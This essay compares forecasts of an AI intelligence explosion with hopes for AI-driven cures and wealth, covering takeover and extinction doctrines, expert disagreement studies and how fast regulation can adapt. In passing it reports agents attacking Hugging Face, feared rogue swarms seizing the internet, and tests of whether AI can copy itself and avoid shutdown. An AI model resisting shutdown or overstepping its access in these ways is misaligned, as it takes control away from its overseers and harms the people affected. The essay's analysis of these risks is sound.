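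Whether the wealth would reach poor people is much less certain. Optimists can point out that useful technology often spreads without charity, as mobile phones did across Africa, and that AI advice already costs only a few cents. Amodei is most hopeful about health, because a central campaign can deliver some benefits to everyone, as the smallpox eradication campaign did. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. AI could also make aid cheaper by providing better information about who needs how much. Sahoo and colleagues' figure is 5.5 times the amount by which the poor fall short of the poverty line, because real programmes lack exact information about need and so waste money.

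The low cost of ending extreme poverty is also the best reason to doubt that AI would end it. If the world could nearly end it for 0.3% of its output and hasn't, more wealth may not change that. An intelligence explosion would make the payments trivial for the countries and companies that owned the AI, but it could also leave poor people with nothing to sell that those owners needed. They would then depend on taxes and gifts from abroad, which have never been large enough.

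## Where the two camps agree and where they part

People who expect an intelligence explosion also worry about who would benefit from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists abundance among its "grand challenges", alongside AI takeover and new weapons of mass destruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse, both researchers at Forethought, see a serious chance that AI far smarter than people will arrive within ten years. They think it could greatly lengthen healthy lives and make everyone rich, but only if people deal with its dangers.

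MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could help a small group seize power. People can't always leave hard decisions to a wiser AI, because some may come before one is available and be difficult to reverse.

### A century of progress in a decade

Both camps expect science to become about ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In his optimistic essay, Amodei expects biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. All three assume that AI will take over most of the work of human researchers, so people who regard AI as a normal technology disagree with both forecasts.

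Amodei's forecast is mainly about biology, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's covers technology in general, including weapons. The twentieth century produced both antibiotics and nuclear bombs. If all of its advances had come within ten years, people would have had about a tenth of the time to agree on rules for using the bombs.

### The optimist who wants to slow down

Amodei holds both views. In August 2026 he wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" and that their best answer to critics would be "actually curing cancer", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Four weeks later he called for an immediate slowdown in AI development to give safety measures time to catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet within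 as little as six months. He also told CBS News that AI's "exponential" progress was a warning sign.

Anthropic had already given self-improvement as a reason for caution. According to Semafor, the company said in June that its models were increasingly able to design and build their own successors, and one of its co-founders wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI work.

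Amodei's two positions are consistent, since AI can cure diseases only if people keep control of it. Still, a one-year pause might delay drugs that depend on future AI by about a year, though it needn't delay drugs already in human trials. Preventing a catastrophe would easily justify that delay, but if the danger is imaginary, the pause would seriously harm patients for no benefit.

### Speed and outcome

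In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines the direction of change with its speed and scale. Someone can agree that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this will happen within a few years. Whether the result will be good is a separate question.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts mainly by the outcome they expect. Under the "dominance" doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. Under the "extinction" doctrine, people lose control of it and probably die out. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work but leaves countries and the economy recognisable. Believers in dominance and extinction largely agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree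 about whether its builders could control it.

Amodei is hard to place in this scheme. Amadori and colleagues put his 2024 essay under replacement, but their definition of replacement excludes AI that makes breakthroughs on its own, which he predicts in the essay. He also hopes there that democracies can turn a lead in AI into a "durable advantage", which sounds more like dominance. And he has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The doctrines therefore describe possible futures better than they describe groups of people, and Amadori and colleagues accept that many experts hedge between them.

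The table below separates speed from outcome. It includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who expects slower progress and large benefits.

| Expected speed | Mainly good | Could be good or bad | High risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Kurzweil | MacAskill and Moorhouse; Clark | Yudkowsky; Christiano |
| Fast but limited | Amodei's 2024 essay; Naam | Amodei in 2026 | – |
| Gradual | LeCun | Narayanan and Kapoor; Acemoglu | – |

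Some of these placements are debatable. Christiano is known for predicting a "slow take-off", but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expects a more sudden change.

The two empty cells describe possible futures. Even without a sudden jump in intelligence, companies and governments could hand more and more decisions to AI until people had no real power left. But most people who fear extinction also expect AI research to accelerate dramatically.

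### Whether AI will transform society at all

Both camps expect AI to transform society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that whether this will happen is a more basic question than whether AI's effects will be good or bad. They call people who expect the transformation "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics".

Fisher and Severini think the two groups disagree less about today's AI than about history and technology in general. They ask whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether innovations will keep outpacing bottlenecks. Progress accelerates if they do, continues steadily if the two stay in balance, and stagnates if bottlenecks outpace innovations.

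Both camps can learn from past forecasts that relied too heavily on one shape of curve. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, made the opposite mistake in 2005. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

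Fisher and Severini are persuasive about long-range forecasts, but they go too far when they say that the debate does not depend on technical questions with scientific answers. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether drugs designed with AI succeed more often. Whether machines can really be intelligent also matters less than they suggest, because a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct whatever we call the system that helped to find it. But where measurements are unavailable, people do rely on their favourite precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor choose the slow spread of electricity, while 80,000 Hours chooses the rapid conversion of car factories in wartime.

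Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in transformative AI can be self-fulfilling. If companies and governments think someone will inevitably build it, each has a reason to try to build it first.

### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion has so far done little to bring the two sides together. In 2022, forecasters and specialists spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much.

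The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive version, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned that it might. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants read background material, debated online, and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the typical concerned participant 31.

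| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

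Even the small fall in the concerned group's estimate had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI from politicians and the public.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

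The groups differed in what they took as normal. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The sceptics also wanted real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

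Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most valuable mental work by 2100. Yet the median sceptic expected people to remain the main force in the world for another 350 years. The groups therefore disagree about how much power intelligence brings, as well as about when AI will have it.

The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. It was also about catastrophe, so a sceptic might still have expected an intelligence explosion. The evidence has also changed since 2023. The attack on Hugging Face was a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, although OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

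### Would steady progress end up in the same place?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith doubts that debates about AI safety should focus on an explosion, and notes that people still disagree about whether one is near. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each gain requires more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in effect, that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI failed at four-digit addition in 2023 but has since solved a million-dollar problem in 88 hours.

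One reason to share Smith's doubt is that steady progress might reach much the same point only a few years later than runaway progress would. Suppose superintelligence is twelve years away at AI's old rate of progress. If the pace doubled and stayed there, superintelligence would arrive in six years. If the pace doubled again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, as in the runaway case described earlier, it would arrive in just under two.

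| | Pace stays doubled | Pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Time to superintelligence | 6 years | Just under 2 years |
| Attempts at regulation that fit, if each takes 18 months | 4 | 1 |
| Final lead over a rival three months behind, in years of old-pace progress | 0.5 | About 6 |

The question of whether superintelligence will arrive within a decade has the same answer under steady progress as in an explosion, but the two cases are very different for a government. With steady progress, it could pass a law, see how it worked and correct it several times. In an explosion, two-thirds of the progress would come in the last six months, and the government would get only one attempt.

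An intelligence explosion would also make a small lead much more valuable, because a company three months ahead would have far better AI than a rival on the same path. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, has argued that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" for this reason.

Steady progress may not reach superintelligence, since it could slow once spending on compute levels off. Still, Smith is right to question a safety debate that concentrates on an intelligence explosion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need one, and neither would the rogue swarms that Amodei fears.

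### Benefits without an explosion

Large benefits don't require an intelligence explosion. AI already helps radiologists find more cancers and gives millions of Indian farmers better rain forecasts. Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, hospitals and governments could spend years putting existing systems to better use. Ending most disease is a much bigger task, but AI that merely matched good human researchers at low cost could bring it closer.

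An intelligence explosion would not guarantee the benefits either. New treatments might still have to wait for clinical trials, and the owners of the AI might keep most of the wealth. People might also lose control of AI altogether, and nothing would then ensure that it worked on curing diseases.

The two forecasts are still connected, because some bottlenecks would slow the progress that each predicts. Chips that run automated AI researchers could also run automated biologists, so a shortage of compute would hold back both AI research and medicine. The two fields would also compete for compute, since a company could use it to build better AI or to look for new drugs. AI's weak research judgement is another shared obstacle, because an agent that drops promising ideas too soon will waste experiments in biology as well as in AI research.

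Other bottlenecks, such as long clinical trials and corrupt governments, mainly limit the benefits of AI, so slow progress against disease and poverty would be poor evidence against an intelligence explosion.

### What still divides them

The two camps differ most seriously over control of AI. Amadori and colleagues quote estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster, ranging from zero for LeCun to more than 95% for Yudkowsky, with Hinton and Christiano at 50%. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Amodei's 10% to 25% includes deliberate misuse by people. But anyone who thinks such a disaster is very likely will see faster progress mainly as a threat, even if it might cure many diseases.

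People who agree that AI can be controlled may still disagree about who will gain. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei called for governments to redistribute wealth, most obviously through progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits. Amadori and colleagues describe a reason to doubt that governments would do this. Rulers who can live off oil depend less on their people, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedoms. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that rulers who could live off AI would be in the same position, and call this the "intelligence curse". Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

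The two camps also differ over how much intelligence can achieve on its own. Amodei expects even a "country of geniuses" to have to wait for experiments, data and permission. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to produce weapons that could disarm a rival at little cost. Many of those weapons would also need factories and tests, so Amodei's limits should slow them too. But some kinds of harm face far fewer obstacles than a cure does. A cyberattack can use existing computers and doesn't need a regulator's safety approval.
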